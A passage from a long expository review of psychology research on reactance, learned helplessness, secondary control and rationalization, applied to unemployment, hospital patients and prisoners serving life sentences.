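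That explanation would be hard to accept without other evidence, but the dissertation also measured how much control people expected over the later task, and the groups did not differ. According to the integrative model, people with the same expectations should behave alike, so the experiment could not test whether resistance turns into passivity. It does show that failing a few puzzles may not change what people expect from a task that looks different, even within the same experiment.

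### Different people at each stage

Nearly all of these experiments compare different people. One group fails once, another fails four times, and each person takes the later test only once. If people are assigned to groups at random, this is a sound way to measure the average effect of more failure. But it cannot show that the people who fought back after one failure are the same people who would have given up after four.

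A group's average score can rise above normal and then fall below it even if no individual's score does both. Suppose people normally solve 10 anagrams out of 20. Half of them are fighters, who would solve 14 after one failure and 10 after four. The other half are quitters, who would solve 10 after one failure and 6 after four. The average is 12 after one failure and 8 after four, the same as it would be if everyone's score rose above normal and then fell below it.

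Mikulincer's finding about blame makes this possibility less likely. Students who usually blamed themselves did better than the others after one failure and worse after four, so the extra resistance and passivity appeared in the same kind of person. He still compared different students at each stage, but the result comes closer to testing the model than an average over all students would.

Testing the same people after every failure interferes with the sequence, because a solvable test gives them back some control. Someone who fails a puzzle, solves five anagrams and then fails another puzzle has not had two failures in a row, and the anagrams may have raised their expectations. An experimenter would need to measure effort during the failures, by recording how many things people try, how hard they press or how long they keep going.

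Stegman and McReynolds came close to testing this sequence in 1978. They asked people to stop a loud sound by pressing a button, but over 50 trials the button worked for only some of them. By the last ten trials, people without control were responding very little. When the button then began to work for them, they did worse than people new to the task.

There was no clear break between the two parts of the experiment, so participants had little reason to think that anything had changed. Six of the ten people in one group had also stuck to a mistaken rule, such as pressing the button exactly once. An observer who counted only button presses might have called them passive, although they thought they were doing the right thing.

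### Better scores as a sign of reactance

Higher scores after failure could have several causes besides a wish to restore a freedom. A student may be annoyed and want to prove himself, or the first task may have made him more alert. Thornton and Jacobs gave people a mental ability test before and after shocks they could not avoid. Those who had learned in advance that nothing would help did better on the second test. The integrative model predicts no resistance from people who expect no control, yet other psychologists have cited this result as support for it. These people may have improved because they had already taken a similar test.

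Wortman and Brehm suspected that some students who score poorly and seem helpless are actually annoyed and refusing to cooperate. Snyder, Smoller and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 1981 by playing music while people who had failed worked on anagrams. They told one group that the music would improve performance. People who wanted to spite the experimenter should then have done worse, but this group did better.

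The result is evidence against simple defiance as the usual cause of poor scores, but it does not rule out other kinds of uncooperativeness, such as not bothering to try. In the same experiment, people who had failed also did better when the experimenters said the music would distract them. The warning gave them an excuse for doing badly, so they may have felt safer trying.

In 1980, Coyne, Metalsky and Lavelle found that people did badly at anagrams after hearing noise they could not stop. They did better if they first imagined mountain scenery, but only when the experimenters explained that this would calm them and help them solve problems. Imagining scenery gave them no experience of control and no evidence that their efforts would work, so their poor performance looks more like a result of stress or distraction than of a settled belief that trying is useless. However, the experimenters'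 explanation might itself have raised people's hopes.

Reactance would be easier to identify if researchers combined several measures. They could ask about anger and hostile thoughts, record people's effort, and offer a way to challenge the restriction. They could also include people who had never expected to have the freedom, as the candy bar experiment did, since reactance should appear only in people who had expected it. These measures would still not fully explain reactance. Schumpe and Leander say the idea that reactance is a motive is largely a theoretical assumption, and note that two reviews covering more than 50 years of research have asked for a better account of the process behind it.

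### A failed puzzle and a lost freedom

A student who has always been good at puzzles, and who hears that this one has a solution, may well expect to solve it. In that sense, failure threatens something he thought he could do. But nobody has forbidden him to solve it, and as far as he knows, he fails only because he isn't clever enough.

The students in Mikulincer's experiment who blamed themselves felt incompetent after four unsolvable problems. Someone who feels incompetent no longer has the freedom in Brehm's sense, because he doesn't feel able to use it. But a prisoner whose door somebody else has locked may lose hope of getting out without doubting that he could walk through it if it were open. The puzzle experiments may therefore exaggerate how much people lose confidence in themselves when others restrict them.

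Some researchers have tried to separate the effects of failure from those of lost control. In *Learned helplessness deficits*, Winefield, Barnett and Tiggemann gave people controllable or uncontrollable outcomes and separately told them whether they were succeeding or failing. People performed worse later if they had experienced uncontrollable outcomes, but not if they had been told they were failing. This supports Hiroto and Seligman's view that helplessness experiments can measure lost control. The dissertation *The effects of expectations of loss of control and experiences of success* is more sceptical, arguing that nobody had shown that perceiving a loss of control causes helplessness.

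Some evidence also suggests that people improve at first when they lose control over something pleasant. In an experiment with 80 participants, some received rewards that did not depend on what they did, for either a standard or an extended period. People with a strong need to achieve did better on a later task after the standard period, but not after the extended one. The procedure did not make them think they had failed, so wounded pride is a less likely explanation here than for the puzzles. But the researchers found that a modified theory of achievement motivation fitted their results better overall than the integrative model.

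The losses in all these experiments are small, brief and voluntary. Students have agreed to take part, know the session will soon end, and keep their other freedoms. Someone who loses a livelihood or a home has to keep living with the loss, may try many ways of reversing it, and has time to find out which work.

Silver and colleagues, including Wortman herself, concluded that uncontrollable outcomes reliably harm later performance, but that several things besides expecting to have no control could explain this. They recommended experiments that more closely resemble the situations researchers want to understand, or studies of uncontrollable events in people's lives.

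## Acceptance and other kinds of passivity that are not helplessness

In Roth and Bootzin's experiment, students got up to tell the experimenter about a blurred picture, and the researchers thought failure had made the students more assertive. *Changing the World and Changing the Self* (Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder, 1982) cited the same result as evidence of submissiveness, because the students had fetched someone in charge instead of dealing with the problem themselves. Psychologists disagreed about what this action meant, and inaction is at least as hard to interpret.

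Rothbaum and colleagues thought psychologists were too quick to conclude that passive, withdrawn or submissive people no longer want control. They distinguished *primary control*, changing circumstances to suit oneself, from *secondary control*, adjusting oneself to circumstances. A tenant who calls the landlord about her heating is trying to gain primary control. If she stops calling and learns to expect a cold flat, so that the cold no longer upsets her, she has gained some secondary control, even though she appears to have given up.

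They expected people to turn to secondary control mostly after primary control had failed, and cited Wortman and Brehm's 1975 paper as part of the evidence that anger and protest come first. They therefore accepted the integrative model's order of events but disagreed about where that sequence usually ends. They also admitted that the evidence for this order was far from clear, and suspected that people often go back and forth.

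### Four kinds of secondary control

People gain *predictive control* by expecting the worst, so that bad news can't disappoint them. During the Iranian hostage negotiations of 1980–81, the parent of one American hostage refused to believe in the talks until the hostages stepped off the plane. This protected the parent, who had no influence over the talks, from another disappointment.

In a 1971 experiment, Mettee found that people will even sacrifice success to avoid later disappointment. He led people to fail at first and then succeed on a test, then gave them the test again so that they could change their correct answers. People who expected a later interview that would very likely confirm their original failure changed more correct answers than people who expected no further feedback. But people who were told that the interview was certain to confirm their failure kept their correct answers.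 Mettee's explanation was that they had no hopes left to protect. Aronson and Carlsmith had reported a similar rejection of unexpected success in 1962, but most attempts to replicate their result failed. Rothbaum and colleagues suggest that the effect appears only when people have some reason to fear disappointment later.

*Illusory control* comes from feeling that luck is on one's side. Ellen Langer found that people grew more confident of winning a lottery the longer they waited for the draw, although they could not affect the result. She thought they were confusing luck with skill. Rothbaum and colleagues think some of them knew it was luck and felt increasingly connected to it.

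This kind of control may affect which losses people resist. In 1974 Cherulnik and Citrin took away a reward that people had expected to be able to choose. They told some people that it hadn't arrived in the mail, and others that the experimenter had decided it wasn't right for them. People who generally believed that luck or other people ran their lives liked the reward more than people who believed they ran their own lives when the mail was to blame, but less when the experimenter had decided. They may have thought of luck as something they had, and reacted when it failed.

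A person gains *vicarious control* by identifying with someone more powerful and sharing in that person's strength. For example, a member of a cult may feel powerful because the leader is. In a 1967 study by Hetherington and Frankie, children tended to copy the picture preferences of their more dominant parent even when they knew that neither parent would find out, which suggests that people don't always submit just to win rewards. Still, groups and leaders often also give their members practical help, so it is hard to show that anyone joins just for the feeling of power.

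Finally, people gain *interpretive control* by finding a meaning in an event that allows them to accept it. Bulman and Wortman interviewed 29 people who had been paralysed in accidents. All of them had asked "Why me?", and all but one had found an answer. Some decided that the accident might have been for the best, because it had slowed them down or taught them about other people.

In a 1975 experiment on reinterpretation, Langer, Janis and Wolfer coached hospital patients to see their stay as a chance to rest, diet and reflect. These patients reported less stress than a comparison group, and staff rated them as less stressed. Since the researchers chose who received the coaching, the new interpretation probably helped. But it may have helped by cheering the patients up rather than by giving them a sense of control, and Rothbaum and colleagues concede that research of this kind can't distinguish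 between these explanations.

### Is it really control?

Almost any passive behaviour could count as secondary control if the only requirement is that it might comfort someone. Rothbaum and colleagues therefore look for signs of effort, because people who have truly given up would not be expected to go out of their way to spoil correct answers, seek out games of chance or search for explanations.

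A 1978 experiment by Frankel and Snyder gives some support to the idea that passive people may have a purpose. After unsolvable problems, participants were more passive on a moderately difficult task than on an extremely difficult one, which is hard to explain if they thought effort was useless. Frankel and Snyder thought the participants were protecting their self-esteem by giving themselves an excuse for failing. Rothbaum and colleagues argue that the participants were avoiding disappointment. They point out that those who held back still reported low self-esteem and were no more likely than others to blame their failure on not trying. On either explanation, some people who look helpless in the laboratory still think effort might work.

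Persistence alone is weaker evidence that passivity serves a purpose. Rothbaum and colleagues take it as a hint of one, noting that Seligman's helpless dogs had to be dragged to safety. But later work on rats attributes long-lasting passivity to overactive serotonin cells, an explanation that doesn't require a purpose. Rothbaum and colleagues also had little direct evidence that people feel more in control when they expect the worst or attach themselves to a leader, and they called for researchers to ask people whether they do.

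Secondary control can also be dangerous. Rothbaum and colleagues repeat a claim by Janoff-Bulman and Brickman that many European Jews who could have escaped in the early 1930s clung to the Nazis' interpretations of events. On this view, they seemed to be giving up but were working hard to accept their situation. The example is contentious, since people also stayed because of family, money or the lack of a visa. But if it is even partly right, people can put great effort into adjusting to something they should have fled.

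Rothbaum and colleagues expect real helplessness mostly in people who are used to primary control, because they fight long and hard and have little energy left for anything else when they lose. In Pittman and Pittman's 1979 experiment, people who believed they controlled their lives did better than others after 20 trials with meaningless feedback, but worse after 60. This complicates the immunization finding that earlier success protected dogs from passivity. A history of control may make people resist for longer and also leave them less prepared for a loss they can't reverse.

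### When people know a loss is certain

Most of the people Rothbaum and colleagues describe adjust after they have failed. *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, a 2012 paper by Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons, reports two experiments on whether people might adjust without failing first. *Rationalization* here means coming to judge a restriction more favourably because it is in force or certain to come.

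In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A comparison group read nothing else. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely come into effect. A third read that the law would come into effect only if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Everyone then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

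Students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably than the comparison group did (p = 0.04). Students who thought it might still fail viewed them less favourably, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Only students who drove often showed these effects. Among them, both differences were significant and about equal in size (standardised coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40).

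One possible explanation is that people assume a law without opponents is a good one. The second experiment tested this on 258 Americans, who read about the dangers of using a mobile phone while driving. Some also read about a planned ban, which was certain, very likely or somewhat likely to take effect. Half read about the United States and half about India. If this explanation were correct, an Indian ban should have affected their opinions too.

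The Indian ban made no significant difference. People who read that the American ban was certain reported caring less about using a phone while driving than people who read about no ban. Those who read that the American ban was uncertain reported caring more, even if the chance of it failing was small. Laurin explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With* that wanting the forbidden thing more is useful if it motivates a fight that can be won. If nothing can be done, she says, "I'm better off if I just give up."

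In the integrative model, people stop resisting because their attempts keep failing. Participants in these experiments made no attempts. Whether they opposed the law or became more favorable to it depended on a sentence telling them how certain the law was. People who see a loss as final may therefore not resist it at all.

This sentence may have removed any expectation of control, and the model predicts no reactance without one. But the model then predicts helplessness, which should be worse in people who care more. Frequent drivers, who had the most to lose from a lower speed limit, were the ones who came to see it more favourably. Approval is hard to describe as despair, although the researchers didn't measure mood or give people a later task, so they can't rule out that some students also felt helpless.

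These findings may not apply to larger losses. A driver can break a speed limit, so even a law that is certain to take effect leaves the freedom partly intact. The experiments also measured opinions a few minutes after people read about a law. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* warns that some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent to rationalize, such as a government decision to arrange all marriages.

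Brehm's experiment also seems to conflict with these results, since people wanted the missing film more. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons argue that the losses in reactance experiments are rarely final, because people can usually get the missing thing somewhere else, as some Miami households did with the banned detergents. But if every loss with a loophole counts as uncertain, very few laws are certain enough to produce acceptance. Acceptance probably depends more on what people believe about the loophole than on whether it exists.

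### When a new rule takes effect

People's opinions of a change can shift when it takes effect, as well as when it becomes certain. Laurin later found this in three field studies of changes that people already expected, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018).

According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, she asked San Francisco residents about a ban on selling plastic water bottles, 29 of them just before it began and 50 in the week after. The later group viewed the ban more favourably, but this is weak evidence because the groups were small and made up of different people.

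She studied a ban in Ontario on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Smokers first estimated how much of their smoking they did there. Then 127 of them answered again two days before the ban, and 121 answered two days after it began. Those who answered after the ban remembered smoking less in these places than they had first reported, while the estimates of those who answered before it barely changed. The smokers apparently made the loss feel smaller by changing their memory of how much they had smoked there.

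The third study surveyed 621 Americans twice before Donald Trump's inauguration and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes towards him improved after he took office, even among people who had preferred another candidate or thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. Laurin surveyed the same people each time, so this is better evidence of individual change than the San Francisco study, although getting an unwelcome president is not the same as losing a personal freedom.

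Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, studied the same question with survey data from 49,674 people and six experiments with 4,629 people. They found that people showed more reactance to planned policies than to those already in force. In the European survey data, people opposed workplace smoking bans more strongly in countries that planned one for the coming year. The British Psychological Society's *Unpopular policies get an easier ride once passed* (2025) reports that opposition fell considerably after the bans began in countries such as Belgium and Scotland.

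In one of the experiments, 719 people were asked to imagine a 30% tax increase on cars, alcohol or meat. Those who imagined that the increase was still to come were angrier than those who imagined that it had already happened. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025), some participants in these experiments were told that a rule was coming and others that it had been in place for a year. Because no participant lived through that year, the experiments show that people feel differently about old and new rules, but not whether this is because their own anger has faded.

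Granulo and colleagues attribute the difference to attention rather than comfort. Before a rule takes effect, people think about what they will lose, and afterwards they think more about what society gains. When 600 people imagined a ban on driving to work, those who imagined it as still to come reported more personal loss and paid less attention to the benefits for society. In another experiment with 622 people, describing the ban's benefits for health, safety and the climate reduced their anger about it before it took effect.

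If people calm down because they think about the public benefits of a restriction, they should find it harder to accept losses that benefit only whoever imposed them. Smoking bans and speed limits have an obvious public purpose, but a tenant whose landlord takes over her spare room for his own storage has no such benefit to think about. The way anger over smoking bans fades may therefore be a poor guide to how she will react.

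Some rules do meet lasting or widespread resistance. Chile's 2019 ban on plastic bags met public resentment and refusals to accept it, which *How do I carry all this now* attributes to the ban disrupting larger daily routines, such as shopping, that involved the bags. In *Vaccination policy reactance*, a mandatory policy led to more reactance than a voluntary one and lowered people's intentions to get a flu vaccine. *Reactance revisited* reports reactance both when a mandate removed the choice to refuse a COVID-19 vaccine and when a shortage removed the choice to have one. But these vaccination experiments used hypothetical situations and didn't follow people after a real mandate began, so they don't contradict the finding that reactance later declines.

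Acceptance also varies with the issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that support for abortion rights in the United States rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade, while opinion shifted less after the Court legalised same-sex marriage.

*Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that people viewed restrictive policies favourably when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. Resistance may therefore require more thought than acceptance, so someone worn out by a loss might accept it without having decided that it is final.

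Rationalization research also draws on the older theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people adjust their attitudes to match their actions. The largest multi-laboratory attempt to repeat one of that theory's standard experiments, discussed in *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024), did not find the expected effect. That weakens part of the background to Laurin's work, but it isn't a direct test of her experiments, which varied how final a restriction seemed.

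### Letting go of a goal

People can also stop pursuing a freedom without coming to like its loss. *Goal disengagement* means withdrawing both effort and commitment from a goal. An evicted tenant who disengages stops appealing, stops making plans that depend on getting her flat back, and looks for somewhere else to live. She may still say it was the best flat she ever had. If she has stopped appealing but lies awake thinking about the flat, she has withdrawn her effort but not her commitment.

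In Eric Klinger's sequence, people become depressed before they recover. If this is right, a low mood can be a stage of letting go. A researcher who met someone during the depressed stage might call him helpless, and would learn only on a later visit that he had been on his way to wanting something else.

Letting go should help most when the goal is out of reach and the person has something else worth pursuing. Rothbaum and colleagues give the example of people with paralysis who accept what they can't reverse and work hard at new skills where effort still makes a difference. They regard knowing when to accept and when to try as good adjustment. They also cite a 1974 study of old people in institutions, in which residents who attributed events to outside forces reported feeling better adjusted than residents who thought they were in control. This doesn't show that letting go made anyone happier,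 because residents who were already content may have had less reason to test how much control they had.

Giving up a goal that is still attainable can be a serious mistake. Someone who has happily settled on other goals has even less reason than a helpless person to check whether the original one is still attainable.

### Telling the kinds of passivity apart

Someone who has stopped resisting could be in any of these states. The table lists differences an observer might look for. These are predictions from the theories and experiments above, and real people will not always fit into one row.

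| Kind of passivity | Mood | Value placed on the lost freedom | What the person does when a way out opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helplessness | Low or anxious | Usually still high | Doesn't try, or is slow to notice that trying works |
| Secondary control | Fairly steady, sometimes guarded | High or low, depending on how the person has adjusted | May distrust the opportunity at first, but can take it |
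| Rationalization | Comfortable with the restriction | Lower than before the loss | Starts to want the freedom again |
| Goal disengagement | Low at first, then recovering | May stay high, though it is no longer a goal | Can take it, but may prefer what they are doing now |

Rationalization and secondary control overlap, because Rothbaum and colleagues count playing down something unattainable as a kind of interpretive control. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons predict that people who have rationalized a loss will want the freedom again. They suggest that citizens put up with a regime that seems permanent, but may turn against it when they see similar regimes fall. They were thinking of the uprisings then spreading through the Middle East. Their experiments didn't test the idea on anyone who had already accepted a restriction.

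Suppose a man has been in prison for years, seems cheerful and says he no longer wants to leave. One morning a guard unlocks his door and tells him he is free to go. If he is helpless, he might stay even though he would rather leave, but then his cheerfulness would be hard to explain unless he was hiding how he felt. If he has been protecting himself from disappointment, he might ask to see the paperwork and leave once he believes it. If he has rationalized his imprisonment, the open door might remind him of what he used to like about being outside. If he has disengaged from the goal of getting out, he might leave right away, or he might first want to finish a course he is teaching.

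His first reaction would not settle the matter. He might stay because he has no home to go to, because his friends are inside, or because he thinks the guard is playing a trick. A better test would let him spend some time outside with a guarantee that he could return. Choosing to go back after that would be better evidence of what he wants than never having left the cell. Seligman and Maier had to drag their passive dogs across the box many times, so someone who has been helpless for a long time may need more than one day out.

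### Wants that shrink to fit

Suppose the prisoner is in a good mood, thinks little of life outside and stays when the door opens. He passes every test for contentment, but he may still have come to want only what he could have. Philosophers call this an *adaptive preference* and often illustrate it with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

There is some evidence that people think less of options they are denied or expect to lose. Mann and Dashiell found in 1975 that men with low draft lottery numbers, who were likely to be called up, tended to think less of the jobs, graduate study and travel they would miss. Ebbesen and colleagues found the same year that children rated forbidden toys lower and played with them less. These results are the opposite of what happened with the missing candy bar.

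Whether the prisoner is doing well depends partly on what makes a life go well. If it is feeling good, his contentment is strong evidence that he is doing well, as long as it lasts. If it is getting what he wants, he is also doing well, but then his jailers could improve his life just as much by persuading him not to want to leave as by letting him out, which is hard to believe. If some things, such as freedom or raising one's own children, make a life better whether or not a person wants them, he may be missing a great deal even though he is content.

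An adaptive preference isn't always a bad one, however. A climber who loses the use of her legs may come to love chess, and she can be right to love it even though she wouldn't have taken it up without the accident. The way a want began doesn't by itself show that it is mistaken. It seems to matter more whether she would keep it if she could climb again, whether she knows what she is giving up, and whether anyone else shaped the want for their own benefit. The climber's love of chess may hold up on all three counts. The prisoner's case is harder, because the people who hold him have an easier job if he doesn't want to leave.

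Even if a prisoner tries life outside and freely returns, his choice may not show that prison was good for him. After years inside, he may have lost the friends, skills and confidence that once made freedom worth having. He could then be right to prefer his cell and still be much worse off than if he had never been imprisoned.

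## Unemployment, hospitals, prisons and other long losses of control

Most losses of control in the laboratory end within an hour or so. Unemployment, a hospital stay or a prison sentence can last for weeks, years or decades, which gives people time to fight back, give up and perhaps recover. If the integrative model is right, people in these settings should resist at first and become passive as their efforts keep failing.

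The effects of these losses are harder to interpret than the effects of failing a puzzle. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to lose their jobs, and people who lose a job usually lose money, routine and social contact along with control. Ideally, researchers would follow the same people from before the loss until years afterwards, and record both how hard they tried and how much control they expected. Most have instead compared different people at different stages of the same kind of loss.

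### Early and late unemployment

*Unemployment stress* (1986) provides the most direct support for the sequence. It compared people who had been out of work for varying lengths of time, along with a group who had jobs. The unemployed had more adrenaline and noradrenaline in their urine and did worse on behavioural tests. The researchers concluded from how people behaved and explained events that reactance appeared soon after they lost their jobs and helplessness later.

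The hormones show that unemployed people were under stress. Fleming, Baum and colleagues had also found this in *Behavioral and biochemical effects of job loss and unemployment stress* (1984). But the body releases both hormones under many kinds of strain, so measuring them doesn't show whether someone is fighting back or frightened. The case for two stages therefore depends on people's behaviour and explanations, and the early and late evidence came from different people.

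A more recent Polish survey found no early resistance. Soral, Bukowski and colleagues (*Prolonged unemployment is associated with control loss*, 2024) questioned 748 unemployed people, of whom 229 had been out of work for up to three months, 230 for four to twelve months and 289 for more than a year. They also questioned 307 people with jobs, chosen to resemble the unemployed in age, gender, education and place of residence. They did not follow anyone from one stage of unemployment to the next.

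If people fight back at first, the newly unemployed should want control more than workers do, take more action and make more plans. All three should then decline the longer people are out of work. If unemployment wears people down from the start, the decline should begin as soon as they lose their jobs.

Soral and colleagues mostly found an immediate decline. The table shows some of their results across the four groups, from people with jobs to people unemployed for more than a year. The Bayes factor measures the evidence for a steady trend. A factor of 10 means the data are ten times more likely with a trend than without one, and a factor of 0.1 means the reverse.

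| What people reported | Change with longer unemployment | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they can no longer change their lives | Rises | Over 1,000 |
| Number of personal projects | Falls | Over 1,000 |
| Withdrawal from stressful situations | Rises | 36 |
| Desire for control | Falls | 33 |
| Willingness to join protests, strikes or boycotts | Falls | 27 |
| Fear and similar emotions | Rises | 24 |
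| Taking action to deal with stress | Falls | 1.8 |
| Irritation and similar emotions | No clear change | 0.1 |

The newly unemployed reported about as much irritation as everyone else. This result fits the integrative model particularly poorly, because under that model reactance should make people angry before they give up. Soral and colleagues also looked separately at people who had lost their jobs within the past month, in case the resistance had been brief, and found no sign of it in them either.

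Desire for control and active coping with stress followed the reverse of the curve the model predicts. Both were lowest among people in their first year of unemployment, higher among those unemployed for longer, and highest among workers. The evidence for these curves was weak to moderate. If they are real, some people may eventually find new ways to cope. That would fit Barber's idea of several switches better than a single rise and fall.

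Soral and colleagues suggest that the first few rejections may quickly teach people that applying makes no difference. In the earlier worked example, a person with two past successes and two past failures gave up at the third failure, and a job seeker could reach that point in a week. But the survey asked about general habits, such as how often people take action in stressful situations, and did not count job applications, so it might have missed the early efforts of someone like the man in Marienthal.

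### Who is still unemployed after a year

Even a steady decline across the groups doesn't show that anyone became more passive. Suppose 100 people lose their jobs on the same day, and none of them ever changes how hard they search. Half search energetically and have a 30% chance of finding work each month. The other half search half-heartedly and have a 10% chance.

After three months, about 17 energetic and 36 half-hearted people are still looking, so 32% of the unemployed are energetic. After a year, only 5% are. A survey would show much less effort among the long-term unemployed, although no individual had given up.

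Soral and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out people who struggled at first and then found work. *Unemployment stress* has the same weakness, since the people who seemed helpless long after losing their jobs may have been less energetic all along. Following the same people over time would only partly solve the problem, because those who find jobs drop out of the group researchers want to study.

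This kind of selection can't easily explain the lack of resistance in the first month, when few people have had time to find new work. A different kind of selection might explain it, if people who already felt they had little control were more likely to lose their jobs. The newly unemployed would then look passive from the start.

### Poverty, low self-esteem or lost control

Unemployment could also make people passive for reasons largely unrelated to control. People may take on fewer projects because they can't afford the bus, or avoid others because they feel worthless. Soral and colleagues tested whether lost control, lower self-esteem or lower well-being best accounted for the link between time out of work and its apparent effects. Lost control was the most consistent explanation.

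In one exception, people who had been out of work for longer found it harder to get started and carry out their plans, and this difficulty was more closely linked to self-esteem and well-being than directly to lost control. They may have struggled to start things because they felt bad, even when they thought the effort might help. The analysis adjusted for age, gender, education and place of residence, but not for income. The data also came from a single survey, so passivity could be a cause of feeling powerless as well as a result.

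People who had been unemployed for longer were more likely to blame unemployment on governments, big corporations and other powerful groups, and slightly less likely to blame the unemployed. This was unexpected because the long-term unemployed were also the most withdrawn, whereas in the laboratory, people who blamed their own incompetence gave up sooner after repeated failure than people who blamed the task.

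They also expressed more prejudice against Jews and Ukrainians. Soral and colleagues interpret the blame and prejudice mainly as ways of protecting self-esteem. Both might also be signs of reactance, which can make people hostile towards whoever they hold responsible. If so, the hostility was not leading to resistance, since the same people were less willing to protest.

The long-term unemployed were no more likely than others to call Polish society fair. This is weak evidence against rationalization, because the questions were about society in general. Also, people tend to rationalize a loss when they think it is certain to last, and few unemployed people can be certain that they will never work again.

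Much of the harm from unemployment seems to be reversible. Kessler, Turner and House reported in 1988 that people who found new jobs regained their earlier mental health, and other studies from that time had similar results. This recovery is compatible with helplessness. One might expect some of the damage to last if unemployment had taught these people that nothing they did mattered, but getting a job is good evidence that one's efforts can work.

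### "Good" and "bad" patients

Hospital patients lose control over when they eat, sleep, wash and see their families. *Hospital Patient Behavior* uses reactance and helplessness to explain how they respond. It proposes that some "good" patients, who are quiet and do as they are told, are in fact anxious or depressed because they feel helpless, and that "bad" patients are angry and resist because staff seem to have taken away their freedoms for no good reason.

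The integrative model implies that a bad patient whose complaints have no effect should eventually become a good one. *Hospital Patient Behavior* cannot show whether this happens, because it reviews earlier ideas and findings and did not follow patients through their stay. It also predicts which people will behave in which way, and in what circumstances. Two patients on the same ward might therefore respond differently from the first day, and each might keep responding the same way throughout their stay.

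Illness makes passivity especially hard to interpret. A man who lies quietly after an operation may feel helpless, but he may also be in pain, sedated or happy to let the surgeon decide. Suppose a nurse tells him that his tablets are causing his nausea and that he can ask for different ones. He has good reason to ask if he trusts the staff, but may keep taking the same tablets if he feels helpless.

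*Hospital Patient Behavior* also considers how staff respond to each kind of patient. If nurses come more quickly to patients who don't complain, a quiet patient who seems to have stopped trying to control anything may instead have learned that being quiet is the one method that gets him what he wants.

The review argues that both kinds of patient run health risks, and that hospitals could reduce these by giving patients more information and a larger role in their care. Explaining a rule may make it seem less arbitrary, and so less likely to arouse reactance. Taking part in decisions gives patients some real control, which should reduce helplessness as well.

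### The first years of a life sentence

Prison takes away more freedoms than a hospital does, and often for much longer. Crewe, Hulley and Wright (2017), in *Swimming with the Tide*, interviewed 125 men and 21 women in England and Wales who had received life sentences for murder at age 25 or younger. All had to serve at least 15 years before they could be considered for release.

Crewe and colleagues compared prisoners who had served less than four years (average age 22), those near the middle of their minimum term (30), and those within two years of its end or past it (46). They interviewed each person at only one of these stages, but asked those further on to recall how they had felt at the start. These memories closely matched what the newer prisoners said.

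Prisoners early in their sentences were often angry and bewildered. Many faced a sentence as long as they had been alive and coped by refusing to think about it. One woman, three years into a minimum term of 25, did not plan her days or weeks. When interviewers asked one man whether he had control over his life, he replied, "You ain't got no control, unless you have got a set of keys."

These prisoners were angry, as reactance theory predicts, but Crewe and colleagues found them largely passive in their daily lives. They put much of their energy into managing shock and anger, or into denying facts they couldn't change. The integrative model puts anger and passivity in separate stages, but these prisoners showed both at once. Brehm's later theory of motivation can explain this if the prisoners saw no chance of getting out.

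Some prisoners early in their terms were appealing against their conviction or the length of their sentence, and while the appeal continued they could put off facing the years ahead. These appeals are the closest thing in the study to the resistance that Wortman and Brehm describe. But the article doesn't report how hard the prisoners worked on their appeals, or whether losing an appeal made them more passive.

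In separate work on the early years, Serena Wright and her colleagues describe suppression and denial as ways of defending against the situation rather than adapting to it. On this view, a prisoner who makes no plans may be protecting himself from a thought he can't bear, which is different from learned helplessness.

### The later years

Prisoners further into their sentences still couldn't leave, but they were much more active. Some divided the time ahead into blocks of five years. Others studied, or built their days around prayer. One man trained to put on muscle in winter and lose fat in summer, and cooked high-protein meals with friends from the gym.

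When the interviewers asked about control, these prisoners acknowledged that officers decided when their doors opened. But they could also list things they did control, such as their education, their fitness and how they reacted to provocation. Many of them seem to have learned for themselves to distinguish what they could control from what they couldn't, which is what Wortman and Brehm wanted therapy to teach.

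This looks more like goal disengagement than learned helplessness, since the prisoners had stopped struggling against the sentence and put their effort into something else. Crewe and colleagues call it acceptance and distinguish it from capitulation. They compare prisoners early in their sentences to people who tread water or swim against a tide, and those further in to people who use the tide to get somewhere.

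Much of this effort had a moral purpose. Prisoners who had come to accept responsibility for a killing often wanted to do something worthwhile with the rest of their lives, or to keep younger people from making the same mistake. One man met his victim's mother, who told him she did not want two lives to go to waste. He said it felt like taking a deep breath for the first time.

Those who accepted their situation did not necessarily approve of it. Many had to set aside their bitterness to adjust, and some still felt desperate or resentful underneath. In *Re-examining the problems of long-term imprisonment*, Hulley, Crewe and Wright surveyed 294 men with similar sentences and found that those at different stages largely agreed about which problems were the most and least severe, so the men who had adapted apparently still found the same things hard.

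A few people played down the loss, sometimes very early. A man who had served one year said the only things he really missed were girls and being able to see his family whenever he wanted. This might be rationalization, though being unable to see his family freely is a large loss.

### How long the change takes

Most prisoners remembered taking several years to come to terms with their sentence. For one man, the loss of his liberty sank in only after five years, when he was playing on a computer and suddenly couldn't breathe. Others began to settle when they moved to a prison with more long-term prisoners, when their appeals ended, or when their friends outside got married and moved on.

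Some people changed much faster. One woman had told a staff member that she would kill herself if she got a life sentence, but found unexpected strength as soon as the court convicted her. Four years later, she could still feel suicidal when she thought about the sentence as a whole. Another prisoner, three years into a minimum term of 29, already called prison home.

Jarman reports in *Life imprisonment in mature adulthood* that men who received life sentences later in life adapted more quickly and pragmatically than the younger prisoners in earlier research. But they did not necessarily come to terms with their crimes, and they often justified the offence and sometimes blamed the victim. A person can therefore settle into prison without the long turmoil or the moral change that many of the younger prisoners described.

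The best evidence on how prisoners change over time comes from studies that interview the same people more than once, but few researchers have done this. Crewe and colleagues describe one such study, which Edward Zamble published in 1992. Over time, the men he studied withdrew from the social life of the prison, kept up their emotional ties with people outside, thought more about the future, and became more positive about the criminal justice system.

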